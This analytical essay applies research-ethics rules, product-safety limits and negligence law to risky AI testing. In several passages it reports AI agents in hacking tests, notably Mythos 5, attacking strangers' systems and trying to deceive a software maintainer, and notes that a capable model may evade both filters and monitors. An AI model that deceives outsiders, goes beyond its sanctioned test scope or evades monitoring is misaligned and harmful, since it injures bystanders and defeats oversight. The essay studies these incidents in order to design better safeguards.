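A developer can argue that it should run a risk because a less careful rival otherwise would. Several companies have written versions of this argument into their safety policies. Suppose a careless company's model would lead to 30 serious attacks a year if it had every customer. A careful company then enters the market and takes half the customers. Its model leads to five attacks a year, and the careless company's model now leads to 15. The total falls from 30 to 20, so anyone who cares about the victims has a reason to welcome the careful company.

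Competition may also make the careless company hurry. If that doubles its attacks per customer, it causes 30 attacks with half the customers, and the total rises to 35. The argument therefore depends on whether a careful developer mostly displaces its rivals or mostly speeds them up. A developer that wants to enter is a poor judge of this, because it profits from concluding that it would displace them. Its belief that it is the most careful company may also be wrong, since every other company in the race can believe the same about itself.

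The argument that a careful company displaces a more careless rival also depends on who bears the risk. If the rival would have exposed the same people to greater danger, the careful company lowers each person's risk, and even a contractualist who judges risks before the outcome is known would find it hard to object. But someone harmed by the careful company whom the rival would have left unharmed gains nothing from the rival's displacement. The argument also doesn't excuse risks that don't help the company compete, such as giving a test agent an unnecessary internet connection.

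Even when the argument about a careless rival succeeds, it shows only that the developer's risk is the lesser evil, not that the developer has authority to decide for everyone else. A government could bind both companies to the same limit, and a developer that sincerely fears its rival should welcome that. A national law can't bind foreign rivals, and Amodei's case against a halt rests partly on the danger that authoritarian states will build advanced AI first. But a government has intelligence about those states and can negotiate with them, so it is better placed than a company to judge whether its citizens should run the risk.

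## Research ethics rules and how they would apply to AI tests

Medical researchers also expose people to risk to learn something, and most countries require an ethics review board to approve their studies first. In the United States, boards follow principles that a national commission set out in 1979 in the health department's *The Belmont Report*. Under these principles, researchers should respect people's choices, limit harm while seeking benefits, and share the burdens of research fairly. The Common Rule, a regulation shared by about 20 federal agencies, turns the principles into conditions for approval. It covers research that those agencies conduct or fund, so it generally doesn't bind a company testing its own AI model, or the UK's AISI. But testers could adopt its method voluntarily.

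### How a board reaches a decision

A US ethics review board has at least five members, including someone who isn't a scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It first asks whether a project is research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to produce general knowledge. A doctor who tries an unusual treatment only to help one patient is practising medicine, but the Belmont Report calls for review if any part of a project is research.

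The board then checks whether anyone counts as a human subject. OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021) summarises a workshop run by the federal office that oversees these boards. It defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information, or obtains and uses information or samples by interacting or intervening with them. If nobody fits that definition, the Common Rule doesn't require the board to go further.

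If a study has human subjects, the board asks whether they face more than minimal risk. A risk is minimal if it is no greater than the risks people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine medical and psychological examinations. A single experienced member can approve many minimal-risk studies without a full meeting. The board can also waive consent for a minimal-risk study if the waiver wouldn't harm the subjects' rights or welfare and the researchers couldn't practicably do the study without it.

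Risks must also be necessary and reasonable. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires a sound research design that doesn't expose subjects to unnecessary risk. In an invented example, researchers plan 200 spinal taps, each with a 10% chance of causing a severe headache, and a statistician shows that 80 would answer the question. The board would cut the number to 80, reducing the expected headaches from 20 to eight. It would then ask whether the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge justify eight headaches. The commission accepted that boards could rarely do this with numbers, but it wanted them to state how they had estimated the risks and to compare alternatives systematically.

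Finally, subjects normally have to consent, which means they understand the study, join freely and can leave at any time. Researchers sometimes need to hide part of a study's purpose because subjects would behave differently if they knew it. The commission allowed this only if the secrecy was necessary, any hidden risks were minimal, and the researchers planned to explain the study to subjects afterwards where appropriate.

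The board can approve the study, demand changes or refuse, and the institution's managers can't overrule a refusal. At OpenAI, by contrast, the internal safety group only makes recommendations and the chief executive decides.

### Harm from the knowledge itself

The Common Rule tells boards not to count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among a study's risks. Hausman (2007), in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, points out that this makes the weighing lopsided, because boards count the importance of the expected knowledge in a study's favour but don't count the harm someone might do with it.

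In a trial of whether an AI model helps novices with virology, for example, a research ethics board would check that the volunteers were safe and count the importance of the finding in the study's favor. It would not consider whether the published method could help a terrorist.

SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), from the committee that advises the US health secretary on research rules, defends the exclusion as a useful boundary. In its example, a board reviewing a study of aggression in the younger brothers of young offenders should consider whether the findings will stigmatise their families, because that harm follows directly from the research. Whether politicians will later send such families to compulsory prevention programmes is outside the board's remit, because that depends on a chain of other people's decisions. Hausman adds that a committee attached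 to one university can't represent everyone whom the knowledge might affect.

Both are good reasons not to ask a hospital's board to make science policy. They also mean that a board's approval of an AI test would not settle whether the developer should release the model, even if the test was meant to inform that decision.

### Bystanders in medical research

The approval criteria leave out bystanders largely because of the scandals that led to those criteria. *Beyond Human Subjects* (Kimmelman, 2012) describes how policy grew out of cases in which scientists abused the people they were studying. Regulators came to see research as a private transaction between a researcher and a volunteer, overseen by the board. The national commission reportedly considered a principle of minimising harm to others but dropped it to simplify its message.

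Yet one of those scandals, the Tuskegee study, also harmed outsiders. The US Public Health Service observed men with syphilis for decades without treating them. According to SACHRP, the government later compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught the disease as a result.

Kimmelman drew attention to bystanders in a 2005 article, and David Resnik and Richard Sharp argued in 2006 that boards should protect them. They reasoned that the duty to avoid harm applies to everyone, but proposed that boards consider only people whom a study affects directly, to keep the work manageable. A board already studying a live vaccine's risks to volunteers is well placed to notice that a volunteer might infect a spouse.

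Hausman agreed that bystanders need protection but thought boards were the wrong bodies to provide it. Much research that endangers bystanders, such as work on plants or nanotechnology, has no human subjects and so never reaches a board. Protecting bystanders may also conflict with protecting volunteers. Because bystanders usually can't consent, they need a stricter standard, which a board used to judging risks to consenting adults might fail to apply.

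He describes a board at the University of Wisconsin that considered transplanting a monkey's liver into a dying patient. The patient had little to lose, but the operation might have introduced a new disease into the human population. The board limited its review to the patient's risks only after hearing that other parties had been alerted to the danger to the public.

Hausman's point about research without human subjects applies strongly to AI. A hacking test can endanger thousands of people without studying any of them, so it might never go to an ethics board. Extending the duties of existing boards would help only if such tests went to them for review.

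### The Zika review and what followed

In 2016 US government researchers received a proposal to infect healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to help develop a vaccine, and an independent panel reviewed it. *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017) found the known risks to volunteers roughly comparable to those of early drug trials. It put the chance of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, at 1.1 to 2.3 cases per 10,000 infections.

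The danger to people outside the study was greater and much less certain. A volunteer could infect a sexual partner, and the virus could then damage a fetus. In a US registry, 6% of pregnancies in infected women resulted in birth defects, while a Brazilian study found abnormalities in 42%. Researchers had found the virus in semen up to 93 days after infection, but most studies of this kind confine volunteers for no more than 10 days.

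The panel concluded that risks to third parties are reasonable only if researchers can reduce them to "near-zero", but it gave no figure for this. It reasoned that third parties generally can't know about the risk, protect themselves or consent. It based the standard partly on malaria and dengue trials, where researchers can isolate volunteers until they test negative.

The panel advised against a Zika trial at that time, though it thought one might be justifiable later. One reason was the risk to others. Another, according to The Hastings Center, was that ordinary field trials were already being planned, so it wasn't clear that deliberate infection would speed up a vaccine enough to justify the danger.

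Panel members then proposed a permanent arrangement in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018). UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability* quotes Shah as saying that "no one is on the hook" for bystanders. Under the proposal, funding agencies would watch for studies that pose a substantial risk to people who can't protect themselves, or that have contentious risks and an uncertain benefit to society. A small group drawn from a national pool of experts and patient representatives would review each study and publish its opinion.

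In 2022 SACHRP sided with Resnik and Sharp, within limits, recommending that boards consider risks to nonparticipants when those risks are more than minimal, and rely on specialist committees where they exist. But its advice doesn't change the law. Steel writes in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026) that US rules still set no specific limit on risks to nonparticipants and don't require their consent.

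Steel thinks it would be unworkable to require consent from everyone affected, for much the same reason that philosophers reject a universal veto on risk. Even a harmless clinical trial may make parking harder for the neighbours. He argues that a democratic community has already given its permission when researchers follow the laws its representatives made. This argument is convincing for a lawful clinical trial, but it does little to justify a test in which an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer, because democracies generally prohibit unauthorised access.

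### When researchers can't ask for consent

Since 1996, a US regulation, 21 CFR 50.24, has allowed some emergency research without consent. It was written for cases such as an unconscious trauma patient who needs treatment within minutes. The patient's condition must be life-threatening, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the study must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must also have no other practical way to do the research.

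Researchers have to consult representatives of the communities where the study will take place, publish its plans and risks before it starts, and publish the results afterwards. An independent committee monitors the data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, wants researchers to consider the community's advice, but Steel notes that researchers don't have to follow it.

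From 2003 to 2006, researchers used this exception to test PolyHeme, a blood substitute, on about 700 trauma patients. People could opt out in advance by wearing a blue bracelet, but only if they had heard of the trial. In the main analysis, 13.4% of the PolyHeme group died within 30 days, compared with 9.6% of those who received standard care, though the difference could have been due to chance.

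A hacking test with open internet access would not qualify for the exception. The bystanders aren't ill and get no treatment, and the tester has time to recruit volunteers. Testers could still consult organisations that represent software developers, and publish the plan and results of each risky exercise. Neither step would let an individual refuse, but developers could point out dangers the testers had missed.

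### Research on dangerous pathogens

The closest precedent for weighing harm to the whole public is the review of experiments that could make a virus more contagious or deadly. The US health department introduced this review in 2017, after a three-year pause in funding some of the work. Officials had to ask whether the research was ethically justifiable, whether its benefits justified its risks, and whether a safer method would be equally effective. They also considered how researchers would communicate the results. The review covered both accidental infection and dangerous knowledge, which the Common Rule largely leaves out.

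In practice, the department reviewed only a few projects. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered a pause in federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to replace the policy within 120 days. The deadline passed that September without a replacement. Trump's order also asked for a strategy to deal with research that gets no federal money, which earlier policies had mostly not covered. AI rules that relied on conditions attached to public funding would have the same gap, since private companies pay for most advanced models.

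### Facebook and the University of Zurich

Two experiments on internet users show how people can become research subjects without knowing it.

| | Facebook (run in 2012, published in 2014) | University of Zurich (2024–25) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 689,003 users, for one week | More than 1,700 AI comments over about four months, in a forum with 3.8 million members |
| Consent | None beyond Facebook's general terms of use | None |
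| Approval | Cornell University's board decided that it didn't need to review the study | A faculty ethics commission gave advice that wasn't binding |
| Aftermath | The journal published an expression of concern, and Facebook set up an internal review process | The university warned the lead researcher, who agreed not to publish |

Facebook's researchers hid some emotional posts from users' news feeds to see whether this changed what the users wrote. When people saw fewer positive posts, they used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. This average effect was small, but the effect could have been larger for a few people, such as users with depression, and the published paper didn't describe any attempt to exclude them.

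Cornell reasoned that Facebook had run the experiment itself and that Cornell's researchers had seen only the results. That left nobody outside the company to review the study before it ran. Some bioethicists defended the experiment, arguing that Facebook's software already filtered posts and that a board could properly have waived consent. But the board would have had to examine the risk before granting a waiver. Facebook drew criticism after publishing what it learned, but it could have run the same experiment purely to improve its product without attracting much attention.

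In the Zurich experiment, AI accounts tried to change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them. The accounts claimed to be, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, another AI model guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. The researchers falsely stated in their instructions to that model that the users had consented. A draft of the results reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

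The ethics commission had called the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers ran the study without telling participants and broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them afterward.

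The university at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. After Reddit announced it was preparing legal demands, the university promised a stricter review process. The commission had noticed the main problems before the experiment began, but could not make anyone fix them.

### Taking a hacking test through the steps

A board reviewing the plan for AISI's July hacking test with open internet access would have counted it as research, because the test was a systematic attempt to learn what models can do. A company that ran the same test only to check its own product could argue that it wasn't doing research, because it wasn't seeking general knowledge.

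It is harder to say whether the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive was a human subject. The agent interacted with the maintainer, and AISI kept a record, but AISI was studying the agent. OHRP's workshop considered a similar case, in which a professor sent letters to 200 restaurants falsely claiming that a meal had caused severe food poisoning. The professor wanted to study how managers respond to complaints, but the letters put the jobs of chefs and waiters at risk. *Journalists, district attorneys and researchers* gives two similar examples of health studies that had no human subjects because they examined institutions, although staff could have lost their jobs or faced discipline.

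An even closer precedent is a 2020 study in which University of Minnesota researchers used false names to send deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, to see whether reviewers would catch the flaws. The researchers said they had stopped the code from being adopted. The university's ethics board, which saw the study only afterwards, decided that it wasn't research on people. The maintainers disagreed strongly. In 2021 a senior Linux developer banned contributions from the whole university, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

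A board could therefore have let AISI's plan through without examining the danger to strangers. Whether the test legally counts as human-subjects research might also change while it runs. If an agent downloaded a company's customer records, the tester would have obtained identifiable private information, and those customers might arguably become subjects. It makes little sense for protection to depend on what an agent happens to steal. A better trigger for review would be whether the test can reach anyone outside it.

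The board would then have to judge whether the risk was minimal. What Mythos 5 did to the maintainer goes well beyond ordinary spam, though AISI could have argued that people who run software projects face spam and attempted fraud every day. But researchers shouldn't be free to attack people just because criminals already do.

The board might still have missed this danger before July. SACHRP advises boards to consider how probable, severe, foreseeable and direct a harm is, and notes that a harm that has never happened before can't ordinarily be predicted, even if it later proves common. AISI's own defence is close to this, but it would no longer work for a second test.

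Next, the board would ask whether AISI could learn the same thing with less risk to outsiders. AISI could have let agents download tools from a list of approved sites and blocked everything else. It could also have started with a few runs, as drug researchers start with a few participants. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected. At that rate, 10 closely monitored runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the problem, if the runs were independent. A rule to stop testing after the first action that affected outsiders would probably have prevented most of the later ones.

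If the research needed contact with real maintainers, the tester could get informed consent from volunteers who agree that an AI agent might approach them at an unannounced time, which would preserve most of the surprise. EU law already requires informed consent for some real-world tests. After the test, the tester would explain it to everyone the agents had contacted. It would also report any harm, because the Common Rule requires that unexpected problems involving risks to "subjects or others" be reported promptly to the board and federal officials. This is one of the few places where the rule mentions outsiders.

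My hypothetical board would probably have approved a closed test quickly and rejected the open one until AISI added these controls. The near-zero standard is stricter and would have ruled out unrestricted access as soon as testers knew that agents might target strangers.

### Objections to using ethics boards

Ethics boards can take weeks or months to approve a study, while outside testers sometimes get only days with a new model, so a slow review could mean that a dangerous model goes on sale untested. A board could reduce the delay by approving a standard set-up once instead of examining every run. It could let tests without outside access go ahead, and require a new review when a tester opens the internet connection or uses a much more capable model. The rule about more capable models would have prompted AISI to revisit its judgement as models improved. Even a month-long review would have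 been shorter than AISI's suspension of its riskiest tests after the incident, which lasted about nine weeks.

Critics also worry about capture, since a board's members often work for the institution whose research they judge, and commercial boards take fees from the companies they review. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported that it had submitted a fake study of a surgical gel to three commercial boards. Two rejected it, but the third approved it unanimously. A board inside an AI company would face similar pressure, particularly if its refusal could delay a profitable model. The 2018 proposal for bystander review reduces this problem by having a funding agency choose the reviewers and publish their opinion. A private developer has no funding agency, so a law or an agreement between companies would have to give somebody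 that role.

The last objection is that doctors and lay members can't judge whether a test environment will contain a skilled hacking agent. A committee of security engineers could make that judgment, while a broader board decided whether any remaining risk to strangers was justified. Hospitals already divide reviews in a similar way, sending questions about radiation to a radiation safety committee and questions about modified viruses to a biosafety committee. The *Menlo Report*, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapted the Belmont principles to computer research and tells researchers to consider people whom they don't study directly.

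Software companies also run thousands of small experiments a day, such as changing the colour of a button, and no board could review them all. Reviewing only tests that could cause more than minimal harm to outsiders would exempt nearly all of them. But someone has to decide which tests qualify, and if testers do so unchecked, the most dangerous mistake may be failing to realise that a test needs review. Anthropic and Irregular, for example, would have had no reason to ask a board about risks to strangers on the internet unless the board's rules also required them to prove that their test environments were offline.

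## Product safety: numerical limits and how they would apply to AI

An ethics review board judges one study at a time, mostly without figures. Regulators of factories, nuclear plants and aircraft have published numerical limits on the risk they will tolerate, so a company knows in advance roughly what standard it has to meet. Makers of medical devices set their own limits under an international standard. Courts apply further tests after someone has been harmed.

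| Activity | Limit | Who set it | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in Britain | 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death for a worker | Health and Safety Executive (HSE) | The most that large groups of workers ordinarily accepted |
| Risks that work imposes on the British public | 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death | HSE | A tenth of the workers' limit |
| Either of these, with little more to do | 1 in a million yearly risk of death | HSE | Tiny beside the ordinary risks of life |
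| US nuclear plants | No more than 0.1% added to neighbours' other risks | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Existing deaths from accidents and cancer |
| Large aircraft | One in a billion per flight hour, for each catastrophic failure condition | Aviation regulators | The accident record |
| Medical devices | No figure in the standard | The manufacturer | The device's medical benefit and current good practice |

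The regulators mostly set their limits at or below the level of harm that people already lived with. AI has little history of such harm outside driving.

### Britain's limits on the risk of death

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates safety at work in Great Britain, including dangers that workplaces create for the public. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three regions. HSE rules out risks in the top region, whatever the benefits of the activity, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the middle region, a company may run a risk if it assesses the risk properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and reviews it periodically. Risks in the bottom region are so small that HSE doesn't usually ask companies to reduce them further, though companies must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

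The top region starts at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. The bottom region starts at 1 in a million for both. HSE first proposed the two upper limits for nuclear power stations. It made the public's limit ten times stricter partly because workers know about their risk and have some choice about taking it. It defended the lower figure by comparing it with the background risk of death, which is about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. Adding a risk of 1 in a million raises that by a ten-thousandth.

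HSE's framework limits the risk that any one person may have to bear. Weighing costs against benefits sets no such limit, which is one of the main objections to that method. Hansson's repairman, with his 90% chance of dying, would be far above HSE's limit. Below the limit, HSE does weigh costs against benefits, and at every level of risk it expects companies to follow established good practice.

HSE admits that "these limits rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 for construction workers and 1 in 388,565 for people in service industries, both well below the limit. Public concern often matters more than the average risk. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, which is below the lowest boundary, but HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began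 licensing companies that run adventure activities for the young, though such deaths had been rare.

HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is expected more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a study of chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the study, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after the operators had made improvements. Elected politicians therefore had a part in accepting this risk, which is not true of most of the figures in the table.

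California's AI law defines catastrophic risk using an accident of similar size, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident, but it gives no frequency. A developer that borrowed HSE's figure would have to show that its models cause such an event less than once in 5,000 years. HSE cautions that the figure may not suit anything very different from a large industrial site.

### Nuclear power

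In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two numerical safety goals for people living near a reactor. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average neighbour's risk of sudden death from other accidents, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to neighbours' risk of dying of cancer from other causes. At American death rates of the time, the goals allowed an added yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million for sudden death and 1 in 500,000 for death from cancer.

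Britain's limit of 1 in 10,000 is the highest risk that HSE will tolerate, and HSE expects nearly everyone to do much better. The first American goal is 200 times stricter, but both American figures were goals in a policy statement, not a regulation. They still influenced later decisions about which safety improvements to require at existing plants. HSE's figure of 1 in a million, the level at which a risk needs little more work, falls between the two American goals.

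With a relative limit, nobody has to decide from scratch how many victims are tolerable, but AI can raise the baseline used to set the limit. If criminals break into 10,000 organisations a year, a 0.1% limit would let AI tests add ten break-ins. If criminals then use AI to double their own total, the allowance for tests also doubles. The goal works for reactors because they don't affect the baseline, which includes deaths from car crashes.

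### Aviation's one in a billion

Aircraft designers list the ways an aircraft's systems could fail and sort them by effect. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure condition that could kill or seriously injure a few people should happen no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. One that could kill many should happen no more than about once in a billion hours, or 114,000 years of continuous flying.

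The limit of one in a billion per flight hour is based on past accident rates and an assumed number of possible failures. Large aircraft had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that designers assumed a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and dividing the total among them gives one in a billion per flight hour for each. The figure of 100 was a rough guess. The FAA has kept the values that engineers worked out for Concorde because aircraft built to them have been acceptably safe in service.

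Aircraft manufacturers calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, rather than flying a billion hours to measure it. If two hydraulic systems fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if a single leak can disable both, and such a leak happens once in 10 million hours, the true rate is about 1,000 times higher than the calculated one. The FAA therefore wants manufacturers to look specifically for shared causes of failure.

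AI developers make a similar calculation when they rely on several safeguards. If three safeguards each stop 99% of attacks and fail independently, together they let through one attack in a million. But a model clever enough to get past a filter may also get past a monitor, so AI developers have less reason than aircraft designers to multiply the failure rates.

Besides the numerical limit, the FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is thought to be. A calculated probability of one in a billion isn't enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

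The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) tightened the binding rules on latent failures, which are faults that nobody notices when they occur. Earlier rules had allowed designs in which a hidden fault plus one more failure could bring down an aircraft. Anthropic's accidents at Irregular had the same structure, because the open internet connection was a hidden fault that did no harm until a model used it. Anthropic has conceded that it relied on a single layer of defence. An aviation regulator would have objected to that design even without an estimate of how often models attack strangers.

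### Medical devices

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, since one level would hardly suit both a thermometer and a heart pump. Instead, the manufacturer writes down its own criteria before it analyses the device, including how it will judge harms whose probability it can't estimate.

For each hazard, the manufacturer then tries first to remove it by changing the design, next adds protective measures such as alarms, and relies on warnings and training only for what is left. It compares the residual risk of each hazard with its criteria. When a risk fails the criteria and cannot practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer may still accept it if evidence shows that the medical benefit is greater. Finally, it judges the overall residual risk of the device, tells users about any significant risks that remain,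 and collects information after the sale in case its judgement proves wrong.

The AI Act's test for high-risk systems, that residual risk be "judged to be acceptable", closely resembles this procedure and leaves the first judgement to the same party. AI developers could copy the early steps fairly easily. Weighing benefits against risks would be harder, because a patient with a heart pump benefits from the device that puts them at risk, while a stranger whom an AI agent could attack bears the risk without the benefit.

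Software needed a special rule because, while parts wear out at a measurable rate, a programming mistake is either present or not, and it causes trouble whenever the right conditions arise. A companion standard, IEC 62304, therefore requires manufacturers to assume, when they classify how dangerous their software is, that it will fail. They then have to show that something outside the software would prevent the harm, or develop the software under stricter controls. Britain's nuclear inspectors were similarly cautious in the early 1990s. They would not accept a claim that a computerised shutdown system would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and they insisted on a simpler hard-wired system as a backup.

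### What courts ask after an accident

The best-known formula for negligence comes from a 1947 American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank after the man in charge had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was at fault if the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). For example, if keeping someone aboard cost $100 and prevented a 1% chance of losing $25,000, the owner should have paid for it, because the expected loss of $250 was greater than the cost.

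British safety law is stricter than Hand's formula, which requires precautions only up to the point where their cost equals their benefit. The Court of Appeal held in 1949, in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, that an employer may refuse a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between its cost and the risk it removes. According to HSE, courts have never specified how large the disproportion must be. Its nuclear inspectors start from a rule of thumb that employers may have to spend up to three times the benefit to reduce risks to workers. For risks to the public, the factor is two if the risk is low and ten if it is high.

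American courts often apply a risk-utility test to a product's design. Under one influential version, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. Florida makes this kind of argument when it claims that OpenAI could have built a safer chatbot.

Companies have reason to fear writing down such comparisons. In a 1973 memo, Ford staff estimated that preventing fuel leaks when vehicles roll over would cost $137 million and bring benefits of about $49.5 million, valuing each of 180 avoided deaths at $200,000, a figure from the US road-safety regulator. A magazine published the memo in 1977 in an article about the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision, and the memo became a symbol of corporate callousness. The cost was about 2.8 times the benefit, so Ford could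 have refused the change under Hand's formula, but HSE's factor of ten for high risks to the public would have required it, even at that low value for a life.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their harm, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

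Both customers and bystanders can claim under the directive, which gives bystanders more than most AI laws do. But it would have done little for the victims of the 2026 test incidents, because companies can't claim under it and it doesn't cover a software maintainer's lost time. A developer can also escape liability by showing that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service, which may be true of a model still under test. In most countries, makers also have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Each new report of an AI agent attacking strangers makes that defence weaker for this kind of defect.

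### The cost of live monitoring

ALARP is meant for questions such as whether a tester should pay for live monitoring. Under the method in HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, the company divides the cost of a precaution by the monetary value of the harm it would prevent, and may refuse the precaution only if the result is larger than a justified disproportion factor.

HSE gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. At 2003 prices, eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283. If the company had to spend up to ten times the benefit, it might have to spend about £93,000. At a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, that would rise to £9.3 million. Engineers can usually tell which of these two risks a plant poses because they have long records of valves and tanks, but an AI developer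 often can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe precisely enough to make the same distinction.

This example applies the method to AI tests, using assumed figures. An organisation runs 2,000 hacking tests a year. Without live monitoring, one test in 1,000 leads to a break-in at an outside organisation, each causing £100,000 in damage on average. Staff who watch the tests and can stop them would prevent 80% of the break-ins and cost £600,000 a year.

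The tests would cause two break-ins a year. Monitoring would prevent 1.6 of them, a benefit worth £160,000, but would cost 3.75 times that amount. If the risk to the public counts as low, the tester may refuse to pay for monitoring because it costs more than twice the benefit. If the risk counts as high, the limit rises to ten times the benefit, so the tester must pay. The table changes one assumption at a time.

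| Change | Yearly benefit | Cost divided by benefit | Required at a factor of 2? | Required at a factor of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £160,000 | 3.75 | No | Yes |
| One run in 200 breaks in | £800,000 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| One run in 10,000 breaks in | £16,000 | 37.5 | No | No |
| Monitoring stops only 40% of break-ins | £80,000 | 7.5 | No | Yes |
| One break-in in 1,000 causes £1 billion in damage | £1.76 million | 0.34 | Yes | Yes |

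The same calculation can include deaths. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000. If one break-in in 100 also led to a death, perhaps by disabling a hospital's computers, the yearly benefit would rise from £160,000 to about £196,000, which isn't enough to change the answer at a factor of two.

The rate of break-ins matters far more. At a factor of two, the answer changes at about one break-in in 530 runs. Nobody knows the real rate that precisely, because published incident rates range from one in 12 to one in 23,500 and measure different things. The last row depends on an even weaker guess. No AI test has caused £1 billion in damage, but malicious code in a popular software package plausibly could, and a one-in-1,000 chance of that much damage outweighs all the ordinary break-ins combined.

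A tester therefore couldn't safely rely on the first row to refuse monitoring. HSE notes that the inputs to such calculations can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and it isn't persuaded by a result that exceeds the limit by less than that. The ratio here, 3.75, is only 1.9 times the limit of two. HSE also doesn't let companies use a calculation to avoid established good practice. Anthropic already asks for live monitoring in tests of this kind. One company's terms probably aren't established practice in HSE's sense, but they would be if a government or standards body adopted them, and a tester then couldn't use the calculation to refuse monitoring.

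HSE's rules on what to count also favour the public, because a company may count only its own costs but must count benefits to everyone. But HSE designed its method for deaths, injuries and illness. To apply it to stolen data, the tester would have to put a price on each kind of intrusion, and the victims might disagree with that price.

### How many clean trials a limit requires

A developer could try to show that a model meets a limit by testing it many times. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, which is where the 3/n rule comes from. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. If it sees one failure, it needs about 4.7 million trials in all.

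HSE's limits are per person per year, so they have to be converted to limits per conversation before a chatbot can be tested against them. The table assumes ten conversations a day per user, and a failure means a conversation that leads to a death.

| Limit | Failure rate that would meet it | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million per test run | 1 in 1 million runs | 3 million runs |
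| HSE's upper limit for the public | 1 in 36.5 million conversations | About 110 million conversations |
| HSE's lower boundary | 1 in 3.65 billion conversations | About 11 billion conversations |
| Aviation's limit | 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours |

A large developer could do the testing in the first row. Software can be copied, so 10,000 agents working in parallel could finish three million one-hour runs in less than two weeks. Anthropic has already searched far more than three million transcripts for break-ins. Testing to the aviation standard would take the same 10,000 agents 34 years.

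A chatbot with a billion users could meet HSE's upper limit, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 per person, and still cause 100,000 deaths a year. HSE devised the limit for the much smaller number of people living near a factory.

The 3/n rule also assumes that trials are independent and that every failure is noticed, conditions that AI tests rarely meet. If a developer produces three million runs by varying 1,000 basic scenarios, and failures depend mainly on the scenario, the effective number of trials is closer to 1,000. The bound is then 0.3%, which is 3,000 times weaker than the one-in-a-million bound that three million independent trials would give. If reviewers also miss half of the failures, the bound doubles.

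The model must also stay the same. Developers release new versions every few months, and clean trials of one version are weak evidence about the next. Mythos 5.1 behaved far better than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations, but a later change could make behavior worse. Giving the same model new tools or longer tasks can also change its behavior.

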